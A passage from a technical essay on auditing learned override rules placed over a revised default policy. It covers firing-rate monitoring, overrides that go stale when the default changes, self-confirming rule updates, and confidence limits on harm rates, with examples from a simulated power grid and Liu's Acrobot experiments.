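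An operator can watch for such changes by tracking the firing rate and the distribution of scores below the threshold. The rate alone isn't enough, because the trigger might fire as often as before but in different situations. Missing inputs can be worse than shifted ones. In a simulated test with an artificial policy, Sarghaleh and Hazrati removed some of the information about each request, and their fixed denials missed 60% of the requests they should have blocked.

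Revising the default can also make an override harmful, because the override was learned to correct faults in the old default. In the made-up power grid, rewiring a strained grid is worth 9.1 points, 3.6 more than the old default. If engineers improve the default until it calms a strained grid 95% of the time, it is worth 9.55 points, and the same override now does 0.45 points worse than the default. This can happen without any change in the inputs or the override's action, and the trigger still fires in the same state.

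None of the three 2026 audit studies tested a revised default, but Liu's Acrobot experiment shows how much such a mismatch can matter. The original rules came from training, when the networks chose actions partly at random, but in use the networks always took their preferred action. Choosing the most confident rule scored −443 with the original rules and −142 when Liu rebuilt them from the networks' preferred actions. Rule coverage was about 95% in both cases, so a coverage check would have missed the problem. On the pole-balancing task, rebuilding the rules slightly lowered the score, from 206 to 191.

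Stale overrides can also keep the system from collecting evidence against them. In another experiment, Liu used extracted rules to force a network's actions during training and updated the rules from the results. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from actions that the rules had forced. The updates never withdrew a rule or changed its action. Similarly, if an override always replaces the default, nobody sees whether the revised default could now handle the case. Randomly withholding the override, where that is acceptable, would show this.

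A designer can tie each override to one version of the default and, when the default is revised, suspend the override until it passes a new test. Engineers can retest a table of 500 exceptions entry by entry, but with a neural trigger they have to retest the whole composite, because no list shows which firings depended on the old default's faults.

When the default changes, the auditor also has to restart the count of harmless overrides, because the earlier ones came from a different composite policy. If engineers revise a grid's default every year and the trigger fires once in 10,000 five-minute decisions, each version produces about ten overrides. Even if all ten are harmless, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is about 26%.
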